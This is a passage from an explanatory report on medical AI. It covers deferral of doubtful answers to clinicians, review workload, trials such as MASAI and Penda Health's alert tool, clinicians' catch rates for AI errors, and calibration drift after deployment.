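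Such gains have been hard to reproduce with real readers in later work. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested learned deferral on 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read both with and without AI help. They also tested a version with a third option, sending the case to a radiologist along with the AI's findings. They repeated the test on two larger datasets, where they had to simulate both the AI and the radiologists who used it.

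| Accuracy | Real readers (Collab-CXR) | Partly simulated (CheXpert) | Partly simulated (VinDr-CXR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Learned deferral | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Learned deferral with optional AI help | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Ordinary learned deferral improved accuracy on the partly simulated data but not with the real readers. The version with optional AI help did much better on all three. On the real readings, it deferred 38% of cases. The 97.5% result came from the best of 40 combinations of router and inputs, so it may be somewhat too high, although most of the other combinations also beat the radiologists and the AI.

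A router given only the finding in question, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, also reached 97.5%. The full router may therefore have learned little more than which reader to use for each finding, which a hospital could write down as a short table. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists' opinions because different radiologists had read different images, so the test doesn't show whether a router can learn the strengths of individual doctors.

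The second reader can also be another AI model, and it may be worse than the first. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) studies deferral from a small language model to a large one. At finding drug side effects in text, the small model had an F1 score of 0.911 and the large model 0.765, where F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Sending every low-confidence case to the large model could therefore have added errors.

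A hospital can also adjust how readily a learned system defers. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), a study of antibiotic prescribing, treats deferral as one more option alongside the drugs. Its reward is

reward for deferring = reward for the doctor's choice + λ

A larger λ makes the system defer more often. Even with a small λ, the system learns to defer when the doctor is likely to be right and to make the decision itself when the doctor is likely to be wrong.

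### When the queue is too long

At three minutes per case, the 400 deferred answers in the running example take 20 clinician hours. If other triggers flagged another 100 of the 600 high-scoring answers, the total would be 25 hours. If the hospital recalibrated the scores but kept the threshold at 0.95, it would have to review all 1,000 answers, which would take 50 hours.

Suppose the 1,000 questions arrive every day and the hospital has two reviewers, each working eight hours. Together they can check 320 cases a day, so with 400 cases deferred daily, the backlog grows by 80 a day. After five days, 400 cases are waiting and a new one has to wait ten working hours, so a warning about a possible emergency could arrive the next day.

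Long waits begin before the queue reaches capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and review times that vary around the average, the average wait is

wait = (a / c) / (c − a)

where a is the number of cases arriving per hour and c is the number a reviewer can check per hour. One reviewer who takes three minutes per case can check 20 an hour.

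| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 21 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 18 to 19 cases an hour doubles the wait. A hospital that plans to keep its reviewers busy all the time will therefore miss short time limits, and adding one more trigger for review can make the queue too long to manage.

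If the hospital can't add reviewers, it has to either choose some cases to leave unchecked or ask reviewers to work faster. In the example, it could release 80 of the answers scored 0.85 each day without review. About 24 of those would be wrong, since 30% of answers at that score are. If reviewers worked faster, they would probably miss more errors.

Reviewers should start with the cases where a delay could do the most harm, which are often not the ones with the lowest confidence. A possible meningitis case with a confidence of 0.94 should come before a vitamin question at 0.60. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) builds workload limits into learned deferral, so that the router accounts for how much work each expert can accept.

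### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence on routing in real care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, the number of readers depended on a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give the rule:

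| Risk score | Readers | Further instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | One radiologist | None |
| 10 | Two radiologists | None |
| Top 1% (9.8 or higher) | Two radiologists | Recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |
| No score | Two radiologists | Follow the ordinary procedure |

The last row covers 368 scans that the AI did not score. These scans went through ordinary screening, so a software failure did not leave any woman with less checking than usual.

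The score ranked scans by risk and did not give a probability of cancer. The supplier had set it so that about a tenth of scans would fall at each level, which makes the workload easier to predict than a probability threshold does. In the trial, only 7.2% of scans scored 10, somewhat fewer than predicted.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with those of Hernström and colleagues.

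| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. That 12% drop could be due to chance, though the trial showed that AI-supported screening did not increase interval cancers by more than its allowed margin of 20%. Some of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

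At least one radiologist read every scan, so these results do not support releasing scans that no radiologist has read. They also do not show how much of the benefit came from routing, because the radiologists could see the risk score and, for scans scored 8 or higher, the suspicious areas the AI had marked. The radiologists did not simply follow the AI, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women whose risk scores were in the top 1%.

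Results from routine screening in Germany are consistent with those of the Swedish trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that in a study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The German study did not assign women at random, so it is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

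### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a clinician sees every patient, and a tool called AI Consult determines when to interrupt the clinician. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. As an officer fills in the record, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to open. Red triggers a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, though the officer still makes the decision.

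Penda defined the colours in the instructions to the model, with examples of each, rather than deriving them from a calibrated score. It changed the wording when officers got too many alerts. Korom and colleagues had doctors rate a sample of visits for errors, so the colours can be checked against those ratings. The table shows the share of visits with an error, by the last colour the tool gave.

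| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Visits marked red had more errors than those marked green in every category except tests, where the colour was almost no help in predicting errors. A third of the treatment plans marked green still contained an error. These rates are approximate because the doctors who rated the visits often disagreed with one another.

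The study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Officers who could see the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues who could not. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff took part in it. The benefit depended on officers acting on the alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see it. After Penda made the tool more reliable and coached its staff, the share fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

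Alerts can fail to reach the clinician, which may have happened in one case where an infant died. The infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when the pop-ups did not always appear, and Penda could not establish whether the officer saw the alerts.

Alerts also take time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Across Penda's 1,000 daily visits, that difference would add roughly 57 clinician hours.

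A later randomised trial of the same tool found no clear benefit to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may not be typical.

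The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The advice can be good even when the interruption was unnecessary, so these ratings do not give a false alarm rate.

Such averages may not reflect the rare cases in which a tool helps detect a serious condition. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her detect a baby's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She says she would have missed it on any other day.

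### An insulin app with a fixed algorithm

UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, does not use its language model to decide the dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the app on December 23, 2025. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. According to the FDA's clearance documents (2025), the app calculates the dose only from a plan set by the patient's clinician.

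The same documents describe several triggers, none of which depends on a confidence score:

- If the patient reports a symptom that is not in the plan, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.
- A symptom that is in the plan can change the dose or lock the app, as the clinician has specified.
- If the dose goes down repeatedly, the clinician has to review the case.
- Unless the clinician sets a different limit, no single adjustment can exceed 20%.

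The lock is a strict trigger for unfamiliar inputs. It prevents the app from raising the dose when a patient has a new problem, but also when the new symptom is harmless. The documents give no figures for how often harmless symptoms trigger the lock, and UpDoc's clearance involved no clinical testing.

The law firm Steptoe reports that UpDoc's maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. The model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm sets the insulin dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers only to a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service", and does not mention a language model. It requires future changes made under the company's approved plan to keep the fixed algorithm, which it calls "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

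This design removes the need for a calibrated confidence in the dose, but the conversation can still introduce errors. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records a blood sugar of 150, the algorithm will calculate the dose for 150 instead of 115. The 20% limit reduces the possible harm, and the app could reduce it further by reading the number back and asking the patient to confirm it.

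## How well clinicians catch the errors sent to them

Sending a doubtful answer to a clinician protects the patient only if the clinician notices when the answer is wrong. Controlled studies suggest that clinicians often don't, even after training in the use of AI. How many errors they catch depends on what they can check and what they already know.

### Catch rate and spoil rate

The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong AI answers that a reviewer replaces with right ones. It equals 1 − m, where m is the share of errors missed in the earlier threshold formula. The spoil rate, s, is the share of right AI answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability a, the accuracy after review is

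a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, which means

c > s × a / (1 − a)

The table shows the catch rate a reviewer has to exceed.

| Accuracy of the AI | If the reviewer spoils 1% of right answers | If the reviewer spoils 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% |
| 95% | 19% | 95% |
| 98% | 49% | Impossible |
| 99% | 99% | Impossible |

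A more accurate AI is harder for a reviewer to improve on. The table counts all errors equally, so review can still be worthwhile below these rates if reviewers catch the dangerous errors and introduce only minor ones.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The older evidence comes mostly from medical imaging. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

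Human advice can mislead doctors too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of language-model advice, run in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

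Doctors offered unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors offered flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors never saw the errors. Part of the gap also reflects the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two.

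Doctors and AI systems can make the same mistake independently, so it matters to compare cases where doctors see the AI's advice with cases where they don't. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the doctor seeing the suggestion, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

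### A full count of corrections and mistakes

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both rates. In the study, 46 doctors who treat skin disease each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctor saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical texts. The doctor then judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and made a final choice.

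The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own errors and abandoned 23 right answers. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Before the doctor saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA clearly helped the doctors, but even with its help they were no more accurate than CORA alone, which was right in 87.5% of these decisions. The doctor ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. The doctor ended up with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, a spoil rate of 10%. When neither the doctor nor CORA had the right answer at first, no doctor found it.

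These doctors worked from written questions and had instructions not to look anything up, so reviewers in a clinic may do better. If they did no better, this is what would happen to the 1,000 answers in the running example:

| Answers reviewed | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 600 scored 0.95 | 20 | 56 |
| 400 with lower scores | 47 | 27 |

Review would improve the low-scored answers and make the high-scored ones worse, so its value depends on how well the confidence score separates the answers it would help from those it would harm. If one error is still counted as equal to 20 reviews, these rates would lower the release threshold from 0.95 to about 0.65. An answer scored 0.65 would be no safer than before, but above that score review would do too little good to be worthwhile.

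Doctors can also trust an AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right kept their answer 85.6% of the time when the AI disagreed. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 10% of the time. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, both figures were about 64%. A reviewer who ignores the AI will resist most of its errors, but the hospital will gain little from having it.

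### Approving a finished assessment

In these experiments, doctors made their own diagnosis with help from an AI. A reviewer of deferred cases often has a different job, which is to approve or edit an assessment that the system has already written. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE with added guardrails:

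1. The chatbot questions the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or personal medical advice.
2. A second program checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it.
3. The system writes a clinical note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads the note next to the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

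Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. The overseeing doctors had more than five years' experience and did not know whether an AI or a human had taken the history. They approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

Independent doctors then compared the diagnoses before and after editing. The edits improved the diagnosis in 4 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. The overseers did better with notes written by less experienced doctors, improving the diagnosis in 12 of 60 scenarios. g-AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate to begin with, so there was less to correct.

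Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the overseers and the raters may have disagreed about what a good note should contain. Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes. Even so, the raters approved of the overseer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and when they disapproved, they objected mostly to the editing.

The overseers were much better at catching invented facts, and corrected them consistently. They could check a symptom against the transcript but had no such reference for a diagnosis. *For the record*, a review of dictation and note-taking software, also reports that clinicians' review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

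Reviewers did worse with drafted replies to patients. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors checked 18 AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. If that range covers the four errors, 25% to 35% of the doctors caught each one.

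### Hiding the AI's answer at first

Asking clinicians to record their own view before they see the AI's answer doesn't prevent them from deferring to it, but it does let a hospital see when a reviewer has changed a right answer. Chanda and colleagues did this for every question, and the doctors still changed 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing doctors the AI's opinion first with showing it second, in a randomised trial of 70 US doctors using a customised GPT-4. The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher than the AI-second group, by 8.9 points. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about 87%,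 so following it usually helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

The study found a problem with letting the AI see the doctor's opinion. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted the case and their own answers into the chat. Although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently first, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answers. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for an independent second opinion, so the hospital should send the model the case without the clinician's view.

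### Reasons and citations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
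| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 63% to 80% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points above the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with reasoning as without it. The group that saw reasoning also received better advice. Among cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, reasoning made no significant difference.

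The list did worst, perhaps because five named diseases look like a complete set of possibilities. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only about seven cases in that format, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a hospital that shows doctors conformal prediction sets should test whether the doctors stop considering diseases outside the set.

Citations can mislead in a similar way, because a passage about the right disease can easily seem to support a wrong answer. In the CORA experiment, doctors whose own answer was right when CORA's was wrong kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and doctors who were already unsure may have been readier to see support.

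### Experience, effort and rare errors

Experience helps, but the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still misrated more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check. A hospital that sends difficult cases to its most junior staff faces both problems.

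Time pressure and extra effort probably lower the catch rate too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance to time pressure and to reassuring explanations, though only three studies support this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If clinicians can approve an answer with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, they will probably approve more answers.

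Rare errors may be the hardest to catch, but none of the trials described here varied how often the advice was wrong. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial contained planted errors, as did 30% of the main set in the mammography experiment. A reviewer of a system that is 98% accurate would see two errors in every 100 answers and might stop looking for them. Doctors who notice several odd suggestions during an experiment may also become suspicious, in which case the measured catch rates overstate how many errors they would catch in ordinary use.

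A hospital can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding known wrong answers to the review queue, provided that none can reach a patient. With 100 such answers, a measured catch rate of 50% would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. The planted errors would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

### Showing the confidence score

The best evidence that a displayed score can help comes from a second randomised trial of doctors trained to use AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating, averaged from three language models of different families, with a red, amber or green light. These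 doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have made the rating look more useful than it would be in practice. There is no particular reason to expect other models to agree with an error that a researcher invented, but they may well share an error that ChatGPT makes naturally.

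Showing people an AI's confidence score can also make them reject good advice. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a set of experiments outside medicine, people who saw the score accepted wrong advice less often (a higher catch rate) but also rejected correct advice more often (a higher spoil rate). Their accuracy did not change significantly.

Few readers notice when an AI's confidence score is miscalibrated. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), also not a study of clinicians, compared overconfident scores with well-calibrated ones. Participants wrongly relied on the AI 41.3% of the time with overconfident scores and 28.2% of the time with calibrated ones. Only 26.2% of those shown overconfident scores recognised the problem. The AI's help still improved their accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 points for those shown calibrated scores. The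 comparison doesn't show whether an overconfident score is worse than no score.

A hospital should therefore check a score on local cases, and recalibrate it if necessary, before showing it to reviewers. If the score separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, hiding it may be better, since a row of answers all marked 80% could reassure reviewers without helping them find the errors.

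Asking doctors to judge whether an AI's diagnoses deserved their trust did not improve their diagnostic accuracy in a small study. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested this step with 20 doctors in Japan. Those who had to judge whether to trust the AI's list of diagnoses judged correctly 61.5% of the time. Their diagnostic accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 46% for doctors who were not asked to do this, a difference that could be due to chance.

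AI advice can also change how confident reviewers are in their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, and their classification changed in 9.7%. The study had no comparison group that reread the mammograms without AI, so the second reading alone may have raised confidence. If AI does raise confidence, a reviewer who agrees with a wrong answer may also be less likely to ask a colleague.

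### Safeguard or transfer of blame

Some developers and clinicians treat human oversight as the main safeguard for medical AI. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE so that a licensed doctor stays accountable for every diagnosis and treatment plan. Bitterman, a researcher quoted by TechTarget, takes a more qualified view, calling a human in the loop "an essential safety step" that "isn't a single solution".

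The opposing argument is that requiring a signature makes clinicians answerable for errors they had little chance of noticing and lets the developer cite it as proof of safety. In the g-AMIE study, for example, overseers had to act as if they were responsible for the patient, but they complained in interviews that the set-up gave them too little opportunity to contact the patient directly or escalate care.

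Supporters of oversight can cite the invented facts that g-AMIE's overseers removed and the 31 right answers that doctors defended against CORA. They can also cite *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations. In that trial, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors weren't copying the reports directly, but it doesn't show that they would have caught an error.

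Critics can point out that review corrected none of the 44 questions that both CORA and the doctor got wrong, and that edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better. The trials measured accuracy and did not examine who is to blame or legally responsible for errors, so they support only the critics' claim that a signature may do little to reduce error.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial that gave doctors access to GPT-4, found no significant gain. Doctors in several later studies did better with AI than without it. Those later results are a reason to give doctors AI advice, but they don't show that doctors can catch the AI's mistakes.

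Oversight is easiest to defend when the reviewer has something the AI lacks, such as the chance to examine the patient, or a record to check the answer against. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary and has a minute to approve it is a much weaker safeguard. If a hospital finds that such reviewers catch 35% of the wrong answers sent to them, its safety plan should assume that the other 65% will reach the patient uncorrected.

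## Auditing calibration after deployment

Hospitals use past cases to recalibrate scores, set thresholds and measure reviewers' catch rates. These figures can go out of date after deployment if patients, medical practice or the system itself changes. Statisticians call such a change drift if it alters the system's performance. A hospital can detect drift with a calibration audit, a planned comparison of the deployed system's confidence scores with verified outcomes.

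### Why calibration changes

The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* notes that patients, protocols and data-collection equipment change over time. With language models, prompts also change and suppliers release updates.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Different patients | A clinic starts to see more older people |
| New treatments or guidelines | Last year's first-choice drug is now the second choice |
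| A new record system | Blood results arrive an hour later, so the model answers without them |
| A changed prompt | A developer asks for shorter answers, and stated confidence rises |
| A supplier's update | The model behind the same name is a different one |
| The system's own advice | A warning leads to early treatment, so the predicted illness never occurs |

A change in patients can have a large effect even if the disease looks exactly the same. Suppose 10% of patients with a cough have pneumonia in winter and 2% in summer, and a system is calibrated on winter patients. To find what a winter score means in summer, convert it to odds and multiply by the change in the odds of disease:

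new odds = old odds × (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90) = old odds × 0.184

A score of 50% means odds of 1, so the new odds are 0.184 and the new probability is 0.184 / 1.184, or about 15.5%.

| Winter score | True chance in summer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 15.5% |
| 90% | 62.3% |

The order of the patients stays the same, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not notice the change. The opposite change is more dangerous for triage. If the hospital had calibrated the system in summer, a score of 1% would correspond to a risk of about 5% in winter. With an escalation threshold of 1%, the system would tell some patients with a risk close to 5% to stay at home.

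A model can also become wrong because medical knowledge changes. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that language models' average scores on medical questions from every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested whether models adopt a changed guideline recommendation, including when the prompt contains evidence from the new guideline, and as its title indicates, they often fail to.

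Drift caused by the system's own advice is especially awkward to correct. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, point out that a useful model can invalidate its own predictions, because doctors treat the patients it flags. Suppose a system correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and early treatment prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients become ill, so the system appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital recalibrated the score to 20% and alerts started at 30%, such patients would no longer trigger alerts. Early treatment might then stop, in which case 40 of the next 100 would become ill.

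Treatment can also change the score itself. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* notes that an alert may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and blood cultures, and those orders may then have influenced the model's score. The hospital therefore has to record what clinicians did after each answer. It also has to follow up some patients the system reassured, because someone told to stay at home may never have the scan that would reveal a missed clot.

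### Drift in older prediction models

The longest records of drift come from conventional risk models. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the next nine years of patients. Discrimination stayed at an AUROC of about 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk.

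Over the same period, the share of patients who developed kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, a predicted risk of 20% that was accurate at the start should have corresponded to an actual risk of about 16.5% by the end. But the links between risk factors and kidney injury also changed. Overestimation grew in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and neural network models.

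Van Calster and colleagues describe a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Among 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual deaths fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the model overestimated risk almost threefold. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on frail patients because anaesthesia and aftercare had improved.

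Kopanitsa's *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

| System | Calibration slope before launch | First 6 months | Later | AUROC before launch | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
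| B: sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D: risk from scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

In Systems A and B, the scores became too extreme within six months, while the AUROC barely changed. System D had the smallest fall in calibration slope but the largest fall in AUROC, so a hospital needs to monitor both measures.

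The causes of drift are less clear. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* lists changes in patients and in the frequency of the outcome as the two main causes. Kopanitsa found that missing and late data were more closely associated with poor calibration than changes in patients were. But the patients in that study changed little. In System A, for example, the share with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so the study could hardly have found a large effect of outcome frequency.

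A sudden change in a hospital's patients can also sharply increase the number of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and part of the increase was probably justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

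A model that replaces an older one still needs local checks. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of the same product on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the paper advises each institution to run its own validation.

### Language models across versions

A hospital that uses a commercial language model may not know when the model has changed. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT's answers to the same 191 UK licensing questions in June 2023 and December 2024, with "GPT-4" selected both times. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with answer options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 for the second increase, which can't be right, because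 a net gain of 26 questions out of 191 implies a p-value of about 0.01 or less. The researchers could not identify the cause of the changes because OpenAI updates the model behind the label without public disclosure.

Updates can also make a model worse. Zhang's *Same Name, Moving Target* (2026) cites a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions.

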